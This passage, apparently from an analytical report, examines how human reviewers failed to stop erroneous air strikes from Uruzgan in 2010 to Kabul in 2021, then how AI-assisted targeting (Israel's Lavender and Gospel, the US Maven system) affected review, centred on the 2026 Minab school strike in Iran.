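A strict limit can also prevent sound strikes. The average number of combatants killed in Pakistan fell from about 32 a month to 17, though the researchers found no sudden drop when the standard took effect. They doubt that the Pentagon would accept such a rule where its own troops are fighting, and cite evidence that restraint in Afghanistan saved civilians but increased US casualties. But Lewis, who reviewed the military's data on the same war, found no apparent increase in friendly casualties.

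## Official investigations of strikes that passed or skipped review

Official investigations sometimes show what a particular analyst or lawyer knew, whom they told, and what the commander did next. Strike records include death counts but rarely these details. Five strikes between 2009 and 2021, all from before large-scale AI targeting, are documented well enough to examine them, although the evidence ranges from a file of more than 2,000 pages to a short public summary.

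### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the attack killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12. US special forces and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod, and their commander believed the vehicles held insurgents coming to attack them.

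The commander could not see the vehicles. A Predator drone was filming them, and its crew in Nevada spoke by radio to an air controller beside the commander. The specialist reviewers were video analysts in Florida whose job was to interpret the footage. They could type messages to the drone crew and to a special forces operations centre in Kandahar, but they could not contact the commander or the controller.

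Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the messages from the investigation file. At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The drone's camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to identify children than rifles, then told the controller there were two "possible" children. The analysts had not qualified their reports in this way, according to the messages an intelligence officer later read to investigators.

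About two hours later, the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew answered "early teens" without first checking with the analysts, who then agreed and changed the count from two children to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) summarises the official finding more simply, saying that the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The messages show that the warning did get through, but in a form that was easy to dismiss. The analysts made it easier to dismiss by lowering their count. They had also reported possible weapons, and the lead analyst found it suspicious that the travellers stopped to pray at dawn.

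At 07:10 the lead analyst wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The crew did not pass this warning on at all. The analyst did not know that, and the team in Florida was astonished when the first vehicle was hit. The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat was "the most conservative call", because it kept the troops on the ground safe. An investigator who had commanded a brigade took "conservative" to mean not firing. In signal detection terms, they disagreed about the threshold, and nobody had settled it before the mission.

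The base in Florida had doubled the number of people watching the video that night, but this did not widen the drone's narrow field of view or provide the missing link to the commander.

No lawyer was advising the drone crew. The air operations centre in Qatar had lawyers, but it did not handle strikes in self-defence, so the commander could get legal advice only from the special forces headquarters at Kandahar and Bagram. Neither headquarters called its lawyer during the night. At Kandahar, the officer on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and all three senior officers were asleep.

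Another reason the lawyer was absent is that the staff at Kandahar did not start the emergency drill, which normally brought the lawyer to the operations floor. The commander had declared an "AirTIC", an unofficial request for aircraft in case fighting broke out. As the request moved up the chain, it became a "TIC", for *troops in contact*, which means that soldiers are already exchanging fire. The helicopter crews therefore thought they were flying to an emergency, but the staff knew that the request was only a precaution.

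A more experienced officer took over at 07:35, was unsure whether the rules would permit a strike, and went to fetch the lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan had arrived in Afghanistan the month before and had little experience of targeting. Soon after 08:00 he asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and was told that they were 12.8 kilometres away and moving farther off. Cowan advised that there were not enough grounds for an air strike and recommended a show of force instead. He had seen no hostile act, sign of hostile intent or heavy weapons, and he thought that anyone who looked like a child on such poor video must be quite young.

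Cowan's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, was under pressure to do the opposite. At 08:20 a colonel at Bagram had telephoned, and Petit understood him to want the vehicles destroyed. The colonel believed they were approaching Khod, but had not looked at a map. Petit nevertheless chose to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, in line with the lawyer's advice.

But the commander at Khod, not Petit, was about to order the strike. He had the authority to act in self-defence, knew nothing of the discussion at Kandahar, and had concluded from intercepted radio traffic that the enemy was surrounding his force. At 08:43 he cleared the helicopters to fire. He later testified that he had told Kandahar of his intention 15 or 20 minutes earlier. Investigators could not confirm this, because the records they had of his reports stopped before 07:00. The duty officer insisted that Kandahar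 would have stopped the strike if it had known.

In the earlier model's terms, the lawyer caught the error and the commander he advised acted on the warning, but the error still went through. The evidence for Cowan's advice comes from interviews held after everyone knew that the dead were civilians, which gave the witnesses reason to stress their doubts. Cowan also contradicted himself, telling investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". However, the other officers agreed that Kandahar had decided to stop the vehicles rather than bomb them.

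Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and command posts for failing to analyse the situation. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan reprimanded four officers, admonished two more, and promised training that would include standard terminology. McHale also recommended banning the term "military-age male", which the drone crew had used for the passengers, because it had come to imply hostility.

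### The Kunduz tankers, 2009

Five months earlier, a German base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had ordered a strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. He feared that insurgents would use the tankers as bombs. The number of dead remains disputed, but Germany later made payments for 91 people.

General Wolfgang Schneiderhan, then Germany's most senior soldier, told a Bundestag inquiry that there were six men in Klein's command post. Klein reportedly did not consult the base's legal adviser. He relied on an Afghan informant for the claim that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. Staff reportedly telephoned the informant at least seven times to check. Repeated calls might reveal an inconsistency, but they could not rule out an error that the informant repeated each time.

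It is unclear whether a lawyer would have prevented the strike, but a lawyer would have had at least two chances to question it. One was the claim that made the strike possible. Anonymous NATO officials, quoted in The Local's *Sources say German officer violated protocol in deadly air strike* (2009), said Klein had told the alliance that German soldiers were in contact with the enemy, although no NATO-led units were near the tankers. Geographical Imaginations puts the tankers 8 to 10 kilometres from Klein's position and notes that a bomber had already left because it was low on fuel, so the claim kept aircraft overhead. The pilots had no easy way to check the claim, but anyone in the command post could have known it was false. A lawyer could have asked which troops were in contact without any expertise in imagery.

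The other opportunity to intervene was a warning pass. According to a press report among the Bundestag's papers, the crews of the F-15 jets asked Klein and his air controller whether they should first fly low over the tankers, which could have scattered the crowd. The crews instead dropped bombs without warning. The pilots were in effect acting as reviewers, and their suggestion made no difference, so a lawyer's might not have either. But the same suggestion might have carried more weight from someone who knew Klein and could ask for his reasons in person.

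Klein had been more cautious before. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2010), a transcript of his evidence in closed session, records that within hours of taking command in April 2009 he requested air support for troops under fire. The aircraft flew low and released flares but dropped no bombs, because nobody had clearly identified the enemy and civilians and farmsteads were nearby.

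Klein's testimony suggests why he may have needed less evidence to strike by September. Four German soldiers and five allied ones had died during his time in Kunduz. A tanker bomb in Kandahar had killed 39 people on 25 August, and his superiors had ordered him to act against insurgents who were seizing vehicles and blocking roads. On the day of the hijacking, an ambush had wounded three of his soldiers. Klein also cited a German army regulation warning that failing to act may weigh more heavily on a soldier than a mistake in acting. A commander who takes that warning seriously will need less evidence before he strikes. Klein gave this account while prosecutors were looking into the case, so it is better evidence of how he justified the decision than of what he was thinking that night.

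DW's *Afghanistan fallout* (2009) reports that NATO's preliminary review found Klein had overstepped his authority and misjudged the situation. German federal prosecutors closed their criminal case against him and explained why in *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W*; a later section covers his criminal liability. A father who lost two sons in the strike then argued that Germany had not investigated it effectively. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that investigators had established the facts thoroughly and reliably. The court did not decide whether Klein should have asked for more advice.

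### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

*Two Calls from Kunduz* (2019), a legal paper, compares the tanker strike with an American one in the same city six years later. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). MSF (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The US military knew where the hospital was and had it on a no-strike list, but the gunship's crew did not have the list. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, said in the Press Herald that the aircraft had taken off at short notice, before anyone had loaded the data.

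In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015), the American commander in Afghanistan, described how the aircrew came to target the hospital. The crew was looking for a building that Afghan forces said insurgents had seized. The coordinates they entered led to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building matching the description they had been given and settled on the hospital. The US officer who requested the strike could not see either building. Equipment on the aircraft had also failed, so the crew could not send video or electronic messages to headquarters.

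They could still use the radio. One minute before firing, they told their headquarters at Bagram that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. The Washington Times (2015) quotes Campbell as saying that headquarters had access to the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

The error was visible for that minute, and catching it required only comparing one set of coordinates with a list, not legal judgement or knowledge of the battle. A person can easily fail to do that in a minute, but software could do it almost instantly. Of the five cases, this one most clearly called for a simple automatic check rather than another expert. The value of such a check depends on the list being correct, as the database error linked to the Minab strike shows.

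According to Campbell, the hospital's staff reached an officer at Bagram by telephone at 02:20, about 12 minutes after the firing began, to report the mistake. Headquarters did not realize what had happened until 02:37, by which time the gunship had stopped firing. The warning was clear and accurate, but the officer who took the call had no quick way to turn it into an order to stop.

Eckel (2016), in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined*, reports that the military disciplined 16 people and court-martialled none. The military also began requiring crews to load no-strike data before take-off. This gives crews the same information as headquarters and addresses the cause of the error more directly than punishment does.

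### Baghuz, 2019

The hospital strike went wrong even though headquarters heard about it in advance. On 18 March 2019, during the last battle for territory held by Islamic State, a US special operations task force called in a jet that dropped three bombs on a crowd beside a river at Baghuz, in eastern Syria. The headquarters with the most legal and technical staff apparently learned of that strike only when it saw the explosion.

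The main public account is a *New York Times* investigation from November 2021. It reported that staff at the air operations centre in Qatar were watching the area on high-definition drone video and were shocked by the strike. One analyst wrote in a chat log that it had hit 50 women and children. An Air Force lawyer at the centre, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, ordered units to preserve the video and reported a possible war crime. When his superiors and military investigators did not pursue it, he went to the Pentagon's inspector general and eventually to the Senate.

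Korsak could do nothing before the strike because the task force had justified it as self-defence, which let it act without the operations centre. The newspaper reported that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of its strikes, according to an officer who had reviewed them. Korsak alleged that officers were deliberately avoiding the fuller process.

A high share of self-defence strikes does not prove that the task force misused the label. Huntley, who advised special operations forces in the region until 2016, thinks such figures should not automatically arouse suspicion. Troops who accompany local allies into battle will come under fire more often, and an enemy without bases or uniforms gives staff fewer chances to plan ahead. He is more concerned about *collective* self-defence, in which US forces strike to protect their allies. Reports on civilian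 harm have found these strikes especially risky in Syria, where there were often no Americans with the allied unit to check what it said. The defence secretary or the president must first authorise such strikes, but commanders can then delegate the decision to subordinates. To find out whether the task force misused the label, someone would need to compare a sample of its claims with the video of each strike.

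The Pentagon reached a different conclusion about Baghuz. After the newspaper's report, the defence secretary asked General Michael Garrett to review the case, and in May 2022 the Pentagon published a summary. Garrett found that the strike killed 52 fighters and four civilians and injured 15 civilians. He concluded that the commander had acted to defend allied Syrian forces who were under attack, had tried to establish whether civilians were there, and had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. Garrett also found that several headquarters had mishandled the reporting and investigation of the strike, but he saw no intention to hide anything.

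Garrett had access to classified evidence that journalists did not have, but he was a serving general examining his own institution, and outsiders cannot check how he decided which of the dead were fighters. The two accounts are more compatible on the role of review. The commander could have acted in good faith on what he had been told and still lacked information that was on a screen in Qatar, because he was reportedly using lower-quality video and did not know about the better feed. If so, the self-defence claim mattered even if it was genuine, because it removed the need to ask the people with the best view.

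Korsak's role also shows how an embedded lawyer can help after a strike. Without his order there might have been less evidence to review, and a general would probably not have reviewed the strike if he hadn't persisted. But this took more than three years, and he had to go outside his chain of command.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Ahmadi was driving a white Toyota Corolla, the type of car described in intelligence warnings of another attack.

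Unlike the commander at Khod, the strike cell could watch the target directly. It followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours as he ran errands, picked up colleagues and loaded containers, which seem to have held water. Staff already thought he was a bomber, so each stop looked to them like a step in preparing a bomb. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. It can make longer surveillance counterproductive, because an innocent person will do more that might look suspicious in eight hours than in eight minutes.

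Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He concluded that nobody had broken the law, and attributed the deaths to confirmation bias, errors in carrying out the strike and poor communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time and clear only to someone looking for it.

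He recommended better information-sharing within the strike cell and with its supporting units, a review of how staff check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias. One such measure was a *red team*, people assigned to argue against the strike. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, which the next section covers, later adopted this idea.

A red team would have had a good chance of helping in this case. Its members would have looked for signs that Ahmadi was harmless, including children near the car, while everyone else was looking for signs of a bomb. A red team also makes objecting less awkward for a junior officer, because colleagues are unlikely to mistake an assigned objection for disloyalty.

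But a red team also argues against sound strikes, so a commander might reject some of those too or learn to discount the objections, as with any reviewer who raises many false alarms. On 29 August, the staff also believed that hesitation could lead to as many deaths as the airport bombing. To make a difference, a red team would need something the strike cell lacked, such as the power to request another drone or to find out who owned the car. There appears to be no published trial of red teams in strike cells, so Said's proposal is a plausible but untested response to one failure.

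### Where the warnings stopped

In all five cases someone had, or could have had, evidence that should have stopped or delayed the strike.

| Strike | Evidence against it | Who could see it | Why it did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Children present, vehicles moving away | Video analysts, and later a lawyer | The drone crew weakened one warning and withheld another, and the lawyer's advice never reached the commander at Khod |
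| Kunduz tankers | No troops in contact | Staff in the command post | Nobody is known to have challenged the claim |
| Kunduz hospital | Building on the no-strike list | Headquarters at Bagram | Nobody compared the coordinates with the list |
| Baghuz | Women and children in the crowd (their number is disputed) | Staff in Qatar | Nobody asked them before the strike |
| Kabul | A child near the car | The strike cell | Nobody noticed in time |

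No commander in these accounts ordered a strike over a lawyer's clear objection. The one lawyer known to have objected beforehand, at Kandahar, persuaded his commander despite pressure from a more senior officer. Deference may still have mattered, since lawyers who keep quiet leave little evidence. But the most visible problem in these cases was that the reviewer had no way to reach the person deciding, or that nobody consulted the reviewer.

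A shortage of time does not explain most of the failures. The strike cell in Kabul had about eight hours, and the drone watched the vehicles in Uruzgan for more than three. The lawyer at Kandahar was on the same base throughout but had only about 40 minutes, because nobody fetched him until after sunrise. Claims of urgency were a more common factor. In at least four of the cases, commanders or their staff invoked self-defence or troops in contact, and in Uruzgan, at Kunduz in 2009 and at Baghuz this let them obtain aircraft or authority with less review. If rules relax review in emergencies, somebody other than the person requesting the strike needs to check that there is an emergency.

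Five cases cannot show how common any of these failures is, and investigations, like casualty records, mostly miss the errors that reviewers prevent. In the earlier example, a reviewer who can see all the evidence stops 12 of 20 wrong strikes. Investigators would look only at the eight that went ahead and find that review had failed in every one. They would also find that review had failed in every case they looked at if the reviewer had stopped only one of the 20. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the one message that turned out to be right from hours of messages, many of them wrong.

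Investigating strikes one at a time can also fail to prevent further incidents. In a passage that Geographical Imaginations quotes, Lewis describes how US forces in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009 would investigate an incident, change their guidance, promise that it would not happen again, and then have another one. In his account, this cycle ended only when an independent team studied several years of incidents together. That team examined cases of possible civilian harm, but not strikes that somebody had called off.

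The Uruzgan investigation documented a kind of decision that normally leaves no public record. If Kandahar's message had reached Khod in time, helicopters would have stopped the vehicles, soldiers would have found families and students inside and let them drive on, and no general would have had reason to interview Captain Cowan about his advice.

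## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Since those strikes, software has taken over much of the work of finding targets. The Israeli military has relied on AI decision-support systems in Gaza since October 2023, and US forces used one on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Neither military has released records of how its reviewers worked. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officers and officials, whose accounts they cannot check against a file like the one on Uruzgan.

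### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which recommends people. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender for *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said that the software rates how likely each resident of Gaza is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

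The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers treat Lavender's list much like an order. For a suspected junior militant, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The officer did not have to look at the raw intelligence.

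If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 15 minutes per name, the same person would need about five years.

Besides being rushed, the 20-second check could catch an error only if the person marked was a woman. Abraham's sources said that Lavender wrongly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, people using a phone that a militant had once owned, and police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Many of them were presumably men, whom the check would pass. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and five of the 100 are women (the five is an invented figure). An officer who never misjudges a voice will still let 95 errors through. In the earlier model's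 terms, the officer's skill c is perfect, but the visible share v is 5 per cent. Giving the same officer ten minutes would help only if the officer used the time to check something other than the voice.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a militant and on where staff set the cut-off score. One source said the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. A lower cut-off produces more names, but the extra names are the least certain, so a figure measured at one cut-off would overstate the accuracy at a lower one.

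The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement the *Guardian* printed in April 2024, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to identify militants. It said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. The military also says legal advisers help check targets.

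The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military described its rules, and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. A rule that an analyst must examine each target does not specify how long to spend or what to check, so an officer who listened to a voice for 20 seconds might have formally complied. Six officers' accounts cannot show what happened across a whole army, though they are specific and largely agree. Knowing how long analysts kept each file open and how many names they rejected would help to establish how well review worked. If a tenth of the names were wrong and analysts rejected almost none, review caught almost none of the errors.

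Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks, commanders could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military denies having such a policy and says it assesses proportionality strike by strike. If the sources are right, the acceptable number of civilian deaths, on which experts disagree widely, was set in advance, so legal advisers had little left to assess.

Less is known about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas "the machine" produced 100 in a day. An officer told Abraham in November 2023 that staff worked through a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Nobody appears to have published an error rate or a review time per building for Gospel. An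 error would also be harder to define, because the software may correctly identify a block of flats as the home of a junior militant, and the block may still be a bad target.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The US system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video using software. The present version, the Maven Smart System, is made by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a program that combines data from many sources and helps staff identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

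Accounts differ on how far AI chose the targets in Iran. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest that an officer accepts could also count as a suggested target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has stressed that humans make the final decisions (The Washington Post, 2026). No public account appears to describe how much an officer did between seeing the software's suggestion and nominating the target, which is the detail that matters for review.

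US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer, because many were fixed sites with folders going back years, which staff could have checked at any time before the war.

The pressure on reviewers seems to have built up earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on *The Washington Post*, reports that staff added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, each with large amounts of intelligence to review. Three sources told CNN that Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for more targets before the war and for weeks after it began, according to a summary by Yuan (2026) for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

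Livingstone also cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Such systems have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. They also measure object recognition, whereas the difficulty at Minab was knowing who used a building.

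### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. According to an AP reconstruction, hundreds of pupils were in the school when news came that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran, at about 9:40. Teachers called parents to fetch their children, and some parents were at the school when it was hit. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

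The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force US planners meant to attack, and its building had once belonged to that base. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships fire at coordinates chosen in advance. Missiles struck at least five buildings in the compound, so the school was probably on the target list as part of the base, and a stray missile isn't needed to explain the deaths.

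The building's change of use had been visible in satellite images for about ten years. Yuan lists the images that CNN examined. In 2013 the school and the base shared one site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, people were apparently playing in the schoolyard.

At least one US analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of an investigation published by the *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg. But the tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody corrected its entry. A US official told the AP that the discovery had not been shared widely enough between agencies, and that the people developing targets did not know the building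 was a school.

The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the data, had also given Iran's navy low priority while it concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

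Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command then used the agency's outdated information to create coordinates for the strike (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). When the agency's data is old, officers are supposed to check the target against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Commanders can also ask for the vetting by national agencies described in the first section. It is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

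The most serious allegation came in July, when Zachary Cohen of CNN reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders "bypassed warnings in critical databases" that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Yuan adds that both MIDB and MARS carried notices that staff had to update the information before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also describes repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

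Short of time, staff first updated the targets that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They did not update many lower-level targets, including the site at Minab. This order made sense for protecting US troops, since a launcher can move within the hour, but it was poor for protecting civilians. A missile aimed at a launcher's former position will often hit empty ground, but a building that has changed hands usually has new occupants.

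CNN's sources are anonymous, and a US official gave the network a less pointed explanation, saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The two explanations are compatible, because commanders could still have declined in February to rely on an entry that had gone wrong over many years.

The Pentagon's findings might resolve this, but it had not published them by mid-October 2026. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a version of the report in April. In May, Cooper said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect no release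 before the midterm elections of 3 November. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility in less than a month.

Cohen also reports a delay that affects later reviewers. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab. Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but one of Cohen's sources insisted both could have gone ahead together.

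### What a reviewer could have seen

The strike at Minab looks like a shared-source error, though perhaps not a pure one. A lawyer who opened the folder would have found a naval facility of a hostile force, which is a lawful target, and a damage analyst would have found no school on the site to protect. Semafor similarly argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. But the reported warnings concerned the age of the site's entry, which anyone working in the database could apparently see.

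| Evidence | Where it was | Available to someone reading only the database entry? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note of 2019 | A tool with no link to the target database | No |
| The fence, the separate entrance and people in the yard | Satellite images | Only if the reader asked for recent images |
| The school's existence | Public sources | Only if the reader searched for it |
| The warning that the entry needed updating | Both target databases | Yes, according to CNN's sources |

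A reviewer could have seen that nobody had recently checked what the building was, even though they could not have seen that it was a school. Noticing this would have required no knowledge of Minab and no skill with images. A legal adviser who asked how old the information was, as Huntley used to, would have had an answer in seconds. No public account appears to establish whether a legal adviser at Central Command asked this question or saw the warnings.

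A weakness of the warnings is that most old entries are still correct. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning and four of those 400 have since become civilian buildings, so only one warning in a hundred points to a real error. A commander who has clicked past dozens without harm will be tempted to click past the rest, and this may be how "expediency" looked to the commanders involved.

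But a warning of this kind leads to a check rather than a cancelled strike, so a false alarm does much less harm than in the earlier examples. If comparing old and new images takes an analyst half an hour, the 400 checks take 200 hours, or ten hours for a team of 20. Staff could start with the other 600 targets on day one and strike the rest as they clear them. Ten hours may be too long for a moving launcher. Buildings on a naval base stay in place, but the people and equipment inside may leave once a war has begun, and planners want to strike before that happens. The commanders therefore had a reason to hurry, though a weaker one than at Uruzgan or Kabul, where staff believed that an attack was about to kill people.

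An imagery analyst with the authority to order a new image could have found the school, and so could software that compared every entry with a current map. A second lawyer reading the same entry as the first would not have helped. Checking a no-strike list would have saved the hospital in Kunduz, but it might have failed here, because the AP's reporting suggests that the list was in poor condition.

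### The civilian-harm programme

The office working on the no-strike lists was part of a new programme. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, then defence secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan placed civilian-harm advisers in the commands that run operations. It also called for measures against misidentification and confirmation bias, including the red teams General Said had recommended. Later that year, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up a central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to support the work with research and training.

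Most of the programme's work was meant to happen before anyone proposed a strike. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist whom ProPublica interviewed, joined the centre in 2024 and headed its branch for assessing civilian harm. He told the AP that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date and that the centre had been updating it.

That work stopped after Hegseth took over in 2025 and cut the centre's staff. Press reports said that the programme lost about 90 per cent of its staff and that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. Bryant said in TribLive that the centre's remaining staff have no budget and are "just sitting there". Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, denied that the command had only one person working on civilian harm but would not give another number. Hegseth also dismissed senior military lawyers.

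Even a team of ten could not have studied 1,000 targets properly on the first day of the war, but it could have done so with several weeks beforehand. If each person spent half an hour per site and worked eight hours a day, the team could review 160 sites a day and finish all 1,000 in a little over six days.

The cuts removed people who might have caught the error and who were working on a related one, but a former Pentagon official overstated the case in telling the AP that the bombing followed naturally from the cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, three years before the programme existed. By Bryant's own account, the programme had still not brought the no-strike list up to date in 2024, when it was near full strength, and an updated list might have saved the school. Iran was also only one of many countries on the list, and nobody has shown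 that the centre would have reached Minab by February 2026.

A broader argument against the programme is that a separate staff for civilian harm slows down commanders who already have lawyers, damage analysts and a legal duty to take precautions. This fits Hegseth's promise to free troops from what he calls "stupid rules of engagement". Two Army lawyers, Charles Pede and Peter Hayden, made a more careful version of the argument in *The Eighteenth Gap* in 2021, before the programme began. They warned that two decades of fighting insurgents had taught soldiers and the public to mistake voluntary restraint for law, and that in a large war against a strong opponent, commanders who hesitated for that reason could lose battles and the lives of their own troops.

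Another objection is that targeting staff may leave it to the new office to limit civilian harm, which would be a case of Sagan's social shirking. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the programme reduced casualties. The programme may have been too new for such evidence to exist, and casualty records are too poor to reveal a modest effect in two or three years.

These objections have some force against advisers who question a strike when minutes count, but much less against someone who spends the months before a war finding out which buildings are schools. Correcting a list in advance does not slow a commander down during a strike. It also imposes no restraint beyond the law, since a working school that nobody uses for military purposes is not a lawful target under any reading. A military that wanted to strike faster would need better lists, because its staff would have less time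 to notice errors. The strongest argument for cutting this part of the programme would be that intelligence agencies should do the work instead, but they were already responsible for the entry on Minab.

### Old data or new software

Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that the cause was probably a common kind of human error in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people, not AI. Similar errors can happen without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, its director, told Congress that July that the CIA had used a faulty method to locate the building, and that the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier.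 An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target by telephone, but the strike went ahead.

The precedent is good evidence that stale records and unheeded doubts are enough to cause such a strike. The history of the entry on Minab also supports this, since the entry had been wrong for years before the war. However, explaining how the entry came to be wrong does not fully explain the strike. Bad entries had existed in the Pentagon's records for decades, and most did no harm because nobody acted on them.

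Software could have contributed by letting Central Command act on so many targets at once. With slower planning tools, it might have had to begin with a few hundred, and a minor building on a naval base might have waited for a later day or never made the list. In the earlier model, this would raise N without lowering p. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how far down the list planners would have gone without Maven, which outsiders do not know. Staff had also been developing targets in Iran for years, and a large force can prepare a long list by hand if it starts early enough.

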